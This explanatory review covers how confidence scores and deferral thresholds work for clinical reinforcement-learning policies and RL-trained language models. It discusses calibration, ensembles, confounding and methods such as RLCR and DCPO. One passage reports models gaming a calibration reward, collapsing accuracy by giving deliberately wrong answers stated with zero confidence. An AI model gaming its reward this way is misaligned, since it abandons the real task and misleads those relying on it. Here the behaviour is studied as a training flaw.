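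Withholding a recommendation may be the wrong response when two treatments are nearly equal. In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) argue that recommending only one is then somewhat arbitrary, so their method returns a set of good treatments instead. The doctor can choose among them by side effects, price or the patient's preference, which a reward based on survival leaves out. A set of options also suits the prescribers LaRocco and colleagues surveyed, who wanted a summary of the competing options in ambiguous cases.

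Tang and colleagues found that very high doses of both fluids and vasopressors sometimes counted as nearly equivalent to giving neither. They suggest that some patients may be so ill that both options lead to similar outcomes. Even so, few doctors would treat the two as interchangeable.

Percentage differences also depend on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose a patient's chance of survival is 55% on one treatment and 54% on another, and there is no discounting. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the treatments' values are 0.55 and 0.54, a difference of about 2%. If survival is worth 100 and death −100, the values are 10 and 8, a difference of 20%. A 5% limit would therefore treat the two options as equivalent only on the first scale. Tang and colleagues use a percentage because a fixed loss matters more to a sick patient than to a healthy one. That is reasonable, but an absolute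 difference in survival would be easier for a clinic to interpret.

### Visit counts

Some programs plan by simulating many possible futures, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, is the best-known example. The visit share of an action is the fraction of simulations that started with it. At each step, AlphaZero's search picks the action with the highest value of

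Q(s, a) + c · π(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where π is the policy's initial guess and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried.

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) proves that the visit shares approach

λ · π(s, a) / (α − Q(s, a))

where λ shrinks as the number of simulations grows, and α makes the shares add up to 1. This is a compromise between the initial guess and the Q-values. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) gives an intuitive description of it, as the distribution at which Q-value plus bonus is the same for every action.

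Here is the formula applied to the woman's Q-values, with c = 1 and an initial guess that favours no option:

| Simulations | Visit share of the SGLT2 inhibitor |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 |

A threshold of 0.7 would withhold the recommendation after 1,000 simulations and accept it after 10,000, even if the extra simulations left every Q-value unchanged. An initial guess that favoured the drug would also raise its share. If the search finds a better treatment late, it may need many more simulations before the shares reflect this.

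Counts of past patients are more useful. Tang and colleagues allow a treatment only if it appears at least five times in the training data for a given health state. If no treatment does, they use the most frequent one. The count measures how much evidence there is for a recommendation, so it can identify recommendations with almost none. It doesn't measure whether the treatment worked, and it depends on how broadly the developers define a "similar" patient.

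### Disagreement in an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task separately. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the networks should give similar Q-values where data are plentiful and different ones where data are scarce, so their disagreement measures *epistemic uncertainty*, the doubt that comes from having too little data. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that the size of the disagreement varies from task to task. A threshold that works in one clinic's system may therefore be meaningless in another's.

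Qin and colleagues use an ensemble of five Q-networks in a prototype for clinical decision support. For each patient it works as follows:

1. Average the five Q-values for each treatment, and choose the treatment with the highest average.
2. For each treatment, divide the standard deviation of the five Q-values by the absolute value of their average. This ratio is the *coefficient of variation*.
3. Take the largest ratio among all the treatments.
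4. Apply tanh, a function that compresses any positive number into the range from 0 to 1.
5. Query an expert if the result is above 0.2.

This is a threshold on uncertainty, so high scores lead to a query. The tanh has almost no effect near the threshold, because tanh(0.203) is 0.2. The rule therefore queries an expert when the standard deviation exceeds about 20% of the average for any treatment.

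Dividing by the average distorts the score when the average is close to zero. With a standard deviation of 0.05, an average of 0.60 gives a final score of 0.08 and no query, while an average of 0.10 gives 0.46 and a query. Subtracting 0.50 from every Q-value would turn the first case into the second without changing which treatment is best. Qin and colleagues rescale rewards so that zero is the average in the training data, which makes zero a fairly arbitrary point.

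Taking the largest ratio among all treatments can also trigger a query when the networks agree on the recommended drug but disagree about one that hardly anyone received. This is cautious, since the rarely used drug might be better, but it could waste a lot of expert time.

The system collects uncertain cases until it has enough for a batch, selects a varied subset, and asks the expert to label them for further training, so these queries aren't quite deferrals. Separate rules check vital signs and contraindications before any treatment goes ahead.

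Qin and colleagues tested the prototype on synthetic patients with ten features and five possible treatments, and partway through they shifted the stream towards older patients. The system queried a simulated expert at 13.05% of steps, compared with 15.48% for a standard Q-learning method. They don't report whether recommendations were worse in the cases that triggered queries, so the lower rate could mean better targeting or just fewer warnings. When the system runs a policy without an ensemble, it substitutes a measure based on the variance of the patient's state and keeps the threshold at 0.2, although the two scales may not match.

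### Agreement on a wrong answer

Networks in an ensemble often have the same design, learn from the same records and differ only in their random starting weights. They can therefore make the same mistakes, which the standard deviation doesn't detect. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an ensemble whose members learned from separate parts of the data but still differed very little in practice, so it underestimated the uncertainty. Developers can add a term to the training that makes the networks differ more. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) reports that this reduced the number of networks needed by up to 90%.

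The training procedure can introduce another shared error. Many methods train all the networks towards one target that is deliberately set low, for example by subtracting the standard deviation of their estimates from the mean. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) prove in *Why So Pessimistic?* that this can instead make the final estimates too optimistic, as happened in 221 of 1,000 simulations of a small artificial problem. They recommend giving each network its own target, which removes this particular error.

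Separate targets can't correct errors in the records. Suppose doctors tended to prescribe SGLT2 inhibitors to patients who exercised more, and nobody recorded exercise. Exercise would lower those patients' blood glucose further, and all five networks would attribute the extra drop to the drug. They might estimate its value at 0.69, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 when the true value is 0.55. The coefficient of variation would be about 0.01, far below the level that triggers a query. Ten times as many records from the same clinics would probably bring the five estimates even closer to 0.70.

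## Are the value estimates behind a recommendation calibrated?

Any score built from Q-values inherits their errors. A Q-value is an average over possible outcomes, so one patient's outcome can't show that it was wrong, but the outcomes of many patients can.

Suppose the program gives a value of 0.60 to 1,000 pairs of patient state and treatment. *Value calibration* means that the average total reward of these patients would be 0.60 if the policy made all their later treatment decisions, and that the same holds for every other value v:

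E[G | Q(S, A) = v] = v

G is the *return*, the total discounted reward after treatment A in state S. If the reward is 1 for reaching an HbA1c below 7% and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, then about 600 of the 1,000 patients should reach the target.

It is hard to check whether a new policy's value estimates are calibrated, because the records show what happened when clinicians, rather than the policy, made the later decisions. If clinicians agreed with the policy at 70% of visits, independently each time, only about 1.4% of patients would have been treated as it recommends for 12 visits in a row.

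### A test that needs only one step

*Bellman calibration* avoids the wait for the full return. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the return with the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

E[R + γ · Q(S′, A′) | Q(S, A) = v] = v

Here A′ is the treatment that the policy would choose in the next state, S′. The records contain the state, the treatment, the reward and the next state, and A′ comes from the policy, so every recorded step is usable even if the clinician did something else at the next visit.

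True values always pass this test, but false ones can too. In this invented example, equal numbers of patients start drug A and drug B. Drug A earns a small early reward, and lasting control at the end earns a reward of 1.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Early reward | 0.10 | 0 |
| Program's value at the second visit | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Program's value at the first visit | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Patients who reach lasting control | 50% | 70% |
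| True average return from the first visit | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The program can't distinguish the two groups at the second visit, so it assigns everyone the overall average of 0.60. Each first-visit value is therefore the early reward plus 0.60. The Bellman calibration error is zero, yet the program ranks the worse drug higher.

Van der Laan and Kallus prove a bound that accounts for this. For state values, the typical prediction error is at most

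√C / (1 − γ) · (Bellman calibration error + refinement error)

The refinement error is what remains after the best possible relabelling of the program's values. The problem in the table is a refinement error, because no relabelling can separate patients who were given the same value. C equals 1 if the policy keeps the same mix of patient states as the records, and grows as the policy moves patients into states less common in the records. With γ at 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so even a small calibration error could allow a large error in the long-run value.

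### Picking the highest estimate

Suppose every treatment available to a patient has a true value of 0.60, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each estimate is right on average, but the policy recommends the treatment with the highest estimate, which is likely to be too high (*maximisation bias*).

| Number of treatments | Average of the highest estimate | Patients whose highest estimate is at least 0.70 |
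|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 7% |
| 25 | 0.70 | 44% |

A threshold of 0.70 on the estimated value would let through recommendations for 44% of patients in the second row, although no treatment has a true value above 0.60 for any of them.

A common remedy uses two networks, one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value. If their errors were independent, the average would return to 0.60. But networks trained on the same records share some errors. Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the two-network method may still overestimate, especially offline.

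### Bootstrapping

Q-learning moves each value estimate towards a target that contains another estimate, a process called *bootstrapping*. That other estimate is the highest one for the next state, so maximisation bias at one visit becomes part of the training target for the visit before.

The woman with diabetes has three options at each of four visits, with a reward only at the end and no discounting. If every option is truly worth 0.60 and each visit adds new errors of the same size, the highest estimate averages 0.64 at the last visit, 0.68 at the third, 0.73 at the second and 0.77 at the first. The estimated value of the option recommended to her today, at the first visit, would therefore be 0.17 too high on average.

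Bootstrapping can also leave values too low if training stops early. In one simulation, van der Laan and Kallus stopped training after four rounds, although rewards continued for 120 steps. The values were too low but still ranked states usefully, and recalibration cut their squared error by about 22%.

### Treatments with few records

If a value is the share of patients who reached the target, an estimate of 0.60 needs about 96 patients to have a standard deviation of 0.05. With five patients, the minimum in Tang and colleagues' sepsis policy, the standard deviation is about 0.22.

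Now suppose that all three of the woman's options are truly worth 0.60, but the estimate for the rarely used one has a standard deviation of 0.22, while the other two estimates have standard deviations of 0.05. If the errors are normal, a policy that picks the highest estimate will choose the rarely used option about 45% of the time, more often than either of the others, and that option's estimate will then average about 0.79.

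A network has to extrapolate the value of a treatment that has no records. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) warn in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* that ordinary Q-learning can overestimate such treatments and select unsafe ones. In Kondrup and colleagues' ventilation study, physicians mostly set the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths at 0–5 cmH₂O, while the two-network learner spread its choices up to 15. Kondrup and colleagues suggest that overestimation may be the cause, but they do not prove it.

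A calibration test on all recorded treatments can miss errors in the values of the treatments a policy recommends. Suppose a model estimates a value of 0.70 for each of 1,000 recorded patient-treatment pairs. The estimate is correct for 980 pairs with a common treatment, but the other 20 involve a rare treatment whose true value is 0.40. The average true value is 0.694, so the estimates appear well calibrated. If the policy recommends the rare treatment to many patients, however, their estimated values will be 0.30 too high. A clinic could also run the test on only the records in which the clinician chose the treatment the policy recommends, if there are enough of them.

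### Confounding by severity

More records reduce random errors, but they don't remove confounding, such as the unrecorded exercise in the earlier example. Severity of illness can also be a confounder. Suppose mild and severe cases are equally common, and 80% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases recover, whichever of two drugs they get. Doctors give the stronger drug to 75% of severe cases and 25% of mild ones, and nobody records severity.

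Among recorded patients, 50% recover on the stronger drug and 70% on the weaker one. A program that learns values of 0.50 and 0.70 is perfectly calibrated on these records, and would also pass a calibration test on new records from the same clinics. But if every patient received the same drug, 60% would recover, whichever drug it was.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) suggests that severity can distort value estimates even when the records include it. The study analysed 44,894 stroke patients from a Korean registry, with six combinations of blood thinners and statins as the possible treatments. The final reward was based on each patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). With a common type of reward, the learned policy appeared to beat the physicians by 0.0069. Adding a penalty for early neurological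 deterioration raised the apparent gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's three-month score from information available before treatment. The new reward measured only how much better or worse the patient did than predicted. With the same adjustment for early deterioration, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

One point on the Rankin scale equals 0.167 in these units, so even the original gain was about 6% of a point. That gain had still passed a standard sensitivity check for unrecorded confounders, but Rhee argues the check doesn't detect prognosis that enters through the reward.

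Subtracting the predicted score from the actual one shifts the value of both policies by the same amount, so it shouldn't change a correct comparison. The drop therefore suggests that the value model had not fully adjusted for severity, though there may be other causes too. The adjusted reward left out the original's extra penalty for death and its bonus for a very good recovery. Rhee also estimates that the adjustment could absorb up to 27% of a real treatment effect.

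A second comparison, with one-year outcomes in 35,744 patients, is cleaner. The gain was 0.0133 when the final reward subtracted the whole cohort's average score, but −0.0004 when it subtracted each patient's predicted score. The evidence still comes from one registry and one author's analysis, and the p-values may be too small because the 15 training runs behind them shared patients. But the study is a good reason to distrust a small gain until someone has repeated the analysis with prognosis removed from the reward.

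### Calibrating the model of what happens next

Some learners first learn a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state after each action, and then plan with it instead of estimating values directly from the records. In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) proposed calibrating the probabilities that such a model gives to possible next states. Their method sets aside part of the data, uses it to fit a correction that maps predicted probabilities to observed frequencies, and plans with the corrected model.

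They state a theorem that, in problems with finitely many states, a policy's value under any calibrated dynamics model equals its value under the true dynamics. The value here is an average over the states the policy visits in the long run. A model that gave every patient the same average probabilities could satisfy the theorem and be as useless as score B in the earlier example. The theorem is also of little help offline, because calibration would have to hold for the states and actions that the new policy produces, and clinicians' records can only confirm it for those that came from the clinicians' own decisions.

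In the experiments, calibration helped most where the original model's assumptions failed. It made almost no difference on two synthetic bandit problems that met those assumptions, but it raised the average total reward on a census data set from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200. Unlike an offline learner, the learners in these tests could try actions and collect more data.

### Recalibrating the values themselves

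Van der Laan and Kallus correct the values after training, whatever method produced them. In their test on Q-values, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train the Q-network on 60% of the recorded trajectories, then freeze it.
2. On another 20%, compute the next reward plus the discounted next value for every recorded pair.
3. Fit a curve that never decreases from the network's values to these targets. This *isotonic regression* produces a staircase, and each flat step becomes a bin.
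4. Replace the values in each bin with the bin's average target. The targets themselves contain values, so recompute them and repeat, keeping the bins fixed.
5. Measure the error on the remaining 20%.

They call this the isotonic-histogram method. They tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 11 policies and 20 random splits of the data. After 1,000 training updates, recalibration reduced the Bellman calibration error by 21.3% by one estimate and 22.9% by another. It barely changed the squared error against the one-step targets, which rose 0.2%, or the error in each policy's estimated overall value, which fell 2.2%.

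The method removed about a fifth of the calibration error without making the predictions noticeably more accurate. It helped more with a network stopped after 100 updates, whose values were further off. Simpler corrections were less reliable. Fitting a straight line or a plain isotonic curve could make the well-trained network's calibration worse.

Recalibration might be most useful when a clinic adopts a program from elsewhere. In a simulation by van der Laan and Kallus, the rewards changed after training on 2,000 old cases, and a straight-line correction fitted to 100 recent cases cut the squared error by 37%. But the new rewards were a simple rescaling of the old ones. If a drug worked differently in the new clinic's patients, correcting the scale wouldn't repair the ranking of treatments.

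*Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) applies the same idea to the weights that importance sampling uses to evaluate a policy, rather than to the Q-values behind a recommendation.

### Values that are meant to be too low

Many offline learners aim for pessimistic values instead of calibrated ones. *Conservative Q-learning* adds this penalty to the usual training error:

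α · (average Q-value of the actions the learner favours − average Q-value of the actions in the data)

Training reduces the penalty, which pushes down the values of unrecorded actions that look good and holds up the values of recorded ones. The constant α sets the penalty's strength. This is a sensible precaution against the errors above, but a conservative value of 0.60 doesn't predict an average return of 0.60, and α doesn't translate directly into a confidence level.

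The penalty can also favour treatments because they are common. Suppose a rare drug has a value of 0.65 and a common one 0.60. If the penalty lowers only the rare drug's value, by 0.10, the policy recommends the common one. Nambiar and colleagues describe this problem in diabetes and sepsis data, where doctors may often have chosen a suboptimal treatment. They reduce it by sampling records of rare treatments more often during training.

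*Confidence-conditioned* learning makes the degree of pessimism explicit. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the value at level δ as the largest number q for which

P(Q\*(s, a) ≥ q) ≥ 1 − δ

where Q\*(s, a) is the true value if the best possible policy follows. With δ = 0.05, a value of 0.55 means at least 95% confidence that the true value is 0.55 or more. In the basic version, the learner subtracts a penalty proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of records of that action in that state. Going from 100 records to 5 makes the penalty about 4.5 times as large.

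The 95% covers only chance variation in which records ended up in the data, so unrecorded severity could still make the bound wrong. This weakens an otherwise attractive criterion for acting on a recommendation. Hong and colleagues prove the guarantee for problems small enough to list every state in a table, given a suitable α. They leave open whether it holds for neural networks, and their experiments used a grid world and Atari games.

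A gate that uses pessimistic values is already somewhat cautious. If the true value is 0.70 and the lower bound is 0.55, a clinic that also requires a wide margin over its usual treatment will defer more patients than is justified. Bellman calibration can be applied after conservative training, but it would remove some of the intended pessimism along with the errors.

Pessimistic training does not guarantee low value estimates in practice either. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) describes conservative Q-learning as effectively setting a lower bound for unseen actions. Rhee's stroke study used conservative Q-learning as its main algorithm, yet estimates taken directly from the learners' Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separate network trained to evaluate the finished policy. The separate network's estimates could also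 be wrong, but the gap is too large for both sets of estimates to be accurate.

### Calibration in clinical studies

Apparently no one has yet measured whether the value estimates for a learned clinical policy are calibrated. The closest attempt is *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* by Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017). They estimated Q-values for the physicians' own policy, grouped them into bins and plotted the mortality rate in each bin, using 3,580 test patients. Mortality was higher where Q-values were lower, and they called the model well calibrated.

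The plot mostly shows how well the values rank patients by mortality. Survival earned 15 points and death −15, so, ignoring discounting, a calibrated value of 9 should correspond to 20% mortality. Raghu and colleagues estimated the relationship between value and mortality from the patients' outcomes and did not compare it with the relationship the rewards imply. They also report that the overall mortality estimated from the curve was 13.9%, against an actual 13.7%. This is weak evidence of calibration because they derived the curve from the same test patients.

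They then used the physicians' curve to convert the learned policy's value into mortality, and estimated a reduction of up to 3.6 percentage points. This assumes that a given value corresponds to the same mortality under both policies. If maximisation bias inflated the learned policy's values, the estimated reduction would be too large.

Later studies take similar approaches. *DeepEN* (2025), on tube feeding in intensive care, also builds its curves from outcomes under the clinicians' policy and applies them to other policies, though it uses values for ordering and calibration, not as direct probabilities. *medDreamer* (2025) plots expected return against mortality for sepsis and ventilation, which again tests ranking. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) uses sepsis data to examine the calibration of a model that predicts which treatment clinicians will choose.

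The sepsis and ventilation teams could run the Bellman test on the records they already have, and Kondrup and colleagues' results are a good reason to do so. They estimated the value of their conservative policy at 0.74, against 0.50 for the physicians, with a reward of 1 for surviving 90 days and −1 for dying. Ignoring discounting, that means survival of 87% instead of 75%, so if the estimate is right, better ventilator settings would prevent about half of the deaths. Failing the calibration test would be a reason to doubt that estimate, although passing it wouldn't rule out confounding by severity.

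## Are language models trained by reinforcement learning calibrated?

Some clinical agents are built on large language models and answer only when a confidence score is high enough. The model may write the score next to its answer, or a separate program may compute it. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning, so the effect of that training on their confidence matters. Calibration is much easier to measure for language models than for treatment policies because researchers can test the models on questions with known answers.

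### A reward for correctness only

In the usual training for reasoning, the model writes several responses to a question, such as a maths problem. An automatic checker gives each response a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), then compares each response with the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

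Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If six of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 0.58 and each incorrect one about −1.73.

This reward does not depend on the model's confidence. A lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model would give every time. "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the reward but never lower it.

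*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that maximising reward pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, and that argument applies here. The expected reward on a question is the total probability of its correct responses, so giving one of them a probability of 1 is always optimal, though it isn't the only optimal solution.

A probability of 1 would be calibrated on the training question, since the response is correct. But the model's probabilities change smoothly as the question changes, so the same response also tends to get a probability near 1 on similar questions, even though changing one number in a maths problem can make it wrong.

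### How overconfident are the models?

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* tested calibration in Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. During GRPO training on maths problems, the model's average confidence on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. When the trained model had to state its confidence, it got 40% of the problems right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.515.

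It is less clear that training made calibration worse. Across five maths benchmarks, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372, while accuracy rose from 46% to 57%. The paper's claim that calibration got worse relies on a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for confidence computed from the model's own probabilities. Under the paper's formula, it can't exceed the ordinary ECE, but the ordinary ECE was only 0.248 after training, so the reported values probably come from a different formula.

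Two other studies separate questions like those in training from other kinds. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B either on maths or on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths. Here is the ECE before and after training with the correctness reward:

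| Study and training data | Similar questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues, maths | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Wang and colleagues, maths | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.52 |

Calibration error decreased on kinds of question familiar from training, where accuracy started to catch up with confidence that was already too high, but increased on unfamiliar kinds. A developer who tested a confidence threshold only on questions like those in training would miss the increase.

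A model's confidence can also be poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A common measure of this is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Damani and colleagues' model, trained on HotpotQA with a reward only for correctness, scored 0.50 even on questions similar to those it was trained on. Raising the threshold therefore wouldn't have helped.

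### Overconfidence from the algorithm

GRPO can produce overconfidence even when the reward is designed to prevent it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, so predicting the true probability gives the highest average reward.

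In a simulation with 20 categories of event, GRPO pushed predictions to the lowest available value when the true probability was below 0.5 and to the highest when it was above 0.5. In a second test, which used results from laboratory experiments, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. Its ECE was 0.29 when trained with GRPO, and 0.04 or less when trained with either of two other algorithms or with GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

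Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the model predicts 0.7 in one response and 0.9 in another. The reward for 0.9 is 0.25 higher if the event happens and 1.10 lower if it doesn't. On average 0.9 is worse, because 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 = −0.15. But with only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation gives the one with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large the gap between them. The prediction of 0.9 now has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so training favours it. Bereket and Leskovec show that with more responses the distortion is less extreme but in the same direction.

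Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, because all the algorithms got 67% or 68% of the gene predictions right with a cutoff of 0.5. Treatment outcomes are also uncertain, since two similar patients can respond differently to the same drug. A developer who trains a model to predict them should therefore probably leave out the division.

### Adding a penalty for miscalibration

Damani and colleagues' remedy is *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

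R = z − (c − z)²

The subtracted term is the *Brier penalty*. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p · [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) · c² = p² − (c − p)²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence c equals the probability p that its answer is correct, and it is then p². For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 1.0 earns only 0.20. Since p² grows with p, the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

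On a version of HotpotQA with some of the relevant paragraphs removed, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for correctness-only training. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On maths, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no change in accuracy. Telling the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.34.

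The improvement only partly carried over to other kinds of questions. The model trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.21 on six other data sets. That was less than half the ECE of the model trained only for correctness, but an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy would still make a threshold of 0.75 hard to interpret. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

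A clinic that can't retrain its model could train a second one to predict whether the first model's answers are right. Damani and colleagues did this for the correctness-trained model. The second model's ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other data sets, only slightly worse than RLCR's, but this approach requires running two large models.

### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model can earn the maximum of 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with only this penalty, its accuracy fell to almost zero on every data set (*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*).

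Adding the correctness reward fixes this only if the penalty's weight, k, is small enough. An answer that has probability p of being correct, given with confidence p, gets an average reward of p − k · p(1 − p). With k = 2 and p = 0.4, that is −0.08, so a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a higher reward, 0. The same is true for every p between 0 and 0.5. With k = 1, the average reward is p², which is never negative.

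| Weight of the penalty | HotpotQA variant, easy | HotpotQA variant, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| 1 | 63% | 20% | 51% |
| 2 | 53% | 10% | 0% |

Tan and colleagues measured these accuracies. On DeepMath, a collection of difficult maths problems, accuracy collapsed on the easy questions too, so the model wasn't abandoning only questions it would probably get wrong. If it had been, a gate with a threshold above 0.5 would have lost nothing. On another maths collection, a weight of 2 didn't visibly reduce accuracy, so a developer can't rely on one successful test.

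Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. The correctness-only reward produced the most overconfident models, and overconfidence generally shrank as the rewards penalized it more. Such penalties could be useful where a wrong prescription is much worse than a deferral. However, the reward that penalized overconfidence most cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions from 53% to 33%.

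Like the cost formula for the threshold, their theory assumes that every answer is either completely right or completely wrong, which suits treatments poorly.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that training for accuracy and calibration together, as RLCR does, makes the two goals conflict. If a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often right, training it to favour correct responses also raises its average confidence. But the proof treats accuracy as fixed when it calculates how to reduce the calibration error. Training also raises accuracy by at least as much as confidence, so for squared error the conflict disappears once the calculation includes this increase.

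The paper's own method, *decoupled calibration policy optimisation* (DCPO), trains the two parts of each response separately:

1. The reasoning and the answer receive only the correctness reward.
2. The stated confidence receives a penalty equal to its distance from a target.
3. The target is halfway between this response's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of correct responses to the same question.

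If six of eight responses are right, the target is 0.875 for the right ones and 0.375 for the wrong ones.

On AIME 2024, DCPO got 41.6% of the problems right and RLCR got 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for correctness-only training. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between RLCR and correctness-only training is about two problems. Across five maths benchmarks, RLCR averaged 56.5% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.139, while DCPO averaged 60.8% with an ECE of 0.128.

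Wang and colleagues compared the same methods, also starting from Qwen3-8B and training on maths:

| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.32 | 43.9% | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.31 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.12 | 44.0% | 0.32 |

Here RLCR loses no accuracy and DCPO has no clear advantage. Most of the evidence, including this result, Damani and colleagues' results, and Tan and colleagues' results for a weight of 1, suggests that the Brier penalty does not reduce accuracy much.

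DCPO's penalty also has a theoretical weakness. It uses the absolute distance between the model's confidence and a target, and Tan and colleagues point out that this doesn't necessarily reward calibrated confidence. Suppose 60% of the responses to a question are right, and the model can't tell which. The targets are then 0.8 for the right responses and 0.3 for the wrong ones. The model minimizes its average penalty by giving every response a confidence of 0.8, which overstates the true chance of being right by 20 points.

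### Too few confidence values

Wang and colleagues trace some of the remaining error to how models state confidence before this training begins. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B and two other open models. Each model mostly stated a few high confidence values, even when its answers were wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5.

The Brier reward can correct only the confidence values that the model states during training. Wang and colleagues prove that training's push towards or away from a value is at most proportional to how often the model states it. A model that states 0.95 in 98% of its responses will rarely state 0.40, even when 0.40 would earn a higher reward. During RLCR training, the ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence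 was only 9.7% lower.

Their solution, *CalibSFT*, adds a training stage before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a confidence target like DCPO's. It then trains the model on an equal number of examples for each target value. For wrong responses, it trains the model only on what confidence to state, so the model doesn't learn to imitate their reasoning.

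With this extra stage, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on non-maths questions, and accuracy rose slightly. Four other methods improved too, but all five still had an ECE of 0.17 to 0.19 on the non-maths questions. The trained models in these studies have at most about 14 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are probably much larger and may behave differently.

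### Agents that answer questions about patient records

*Trustworthy Agents for Electronic Health Records through Confidence Estimation* presents TrustEHRAgent, which writes code to look up answers in hospital databases. It computes its confidence as follows:

1. At each step the agent rates its own confidence from 0 to 10.
2. A language model reads the question, the steps with their ratings and the final answer.
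3. That model gives a probability to each of five levels of reliability.
4. The average level, divided by the highest possible level, is the confidence C.

The researchers tested the agent on 580 questions for each of two intensive-care databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. For each limit on the share of delivered answers that may be wrong, they took the threshold that gave the most correct answers:

| Wrong answers allowed | Correct answers, MIMIC-III | Correct answers, eICU |
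|---|---|---|
| No limit | 62.1% | 59.8% |
| At most 50% | 62.1% | 59.8% |
| At most 30% | 44.2% | 25.3% |
| At most 10% | 3.3% | 2.2% |

The percentages are shares of all questions, including those the agent declined. When at most 10% of the answers it gave could be wrong, the agent correctly answered about 19 of the 580 MIMIC-III questions. For two simpler agents with confidence scores, no threshold kept the share of wrong answers among those given within even the 30% limit.

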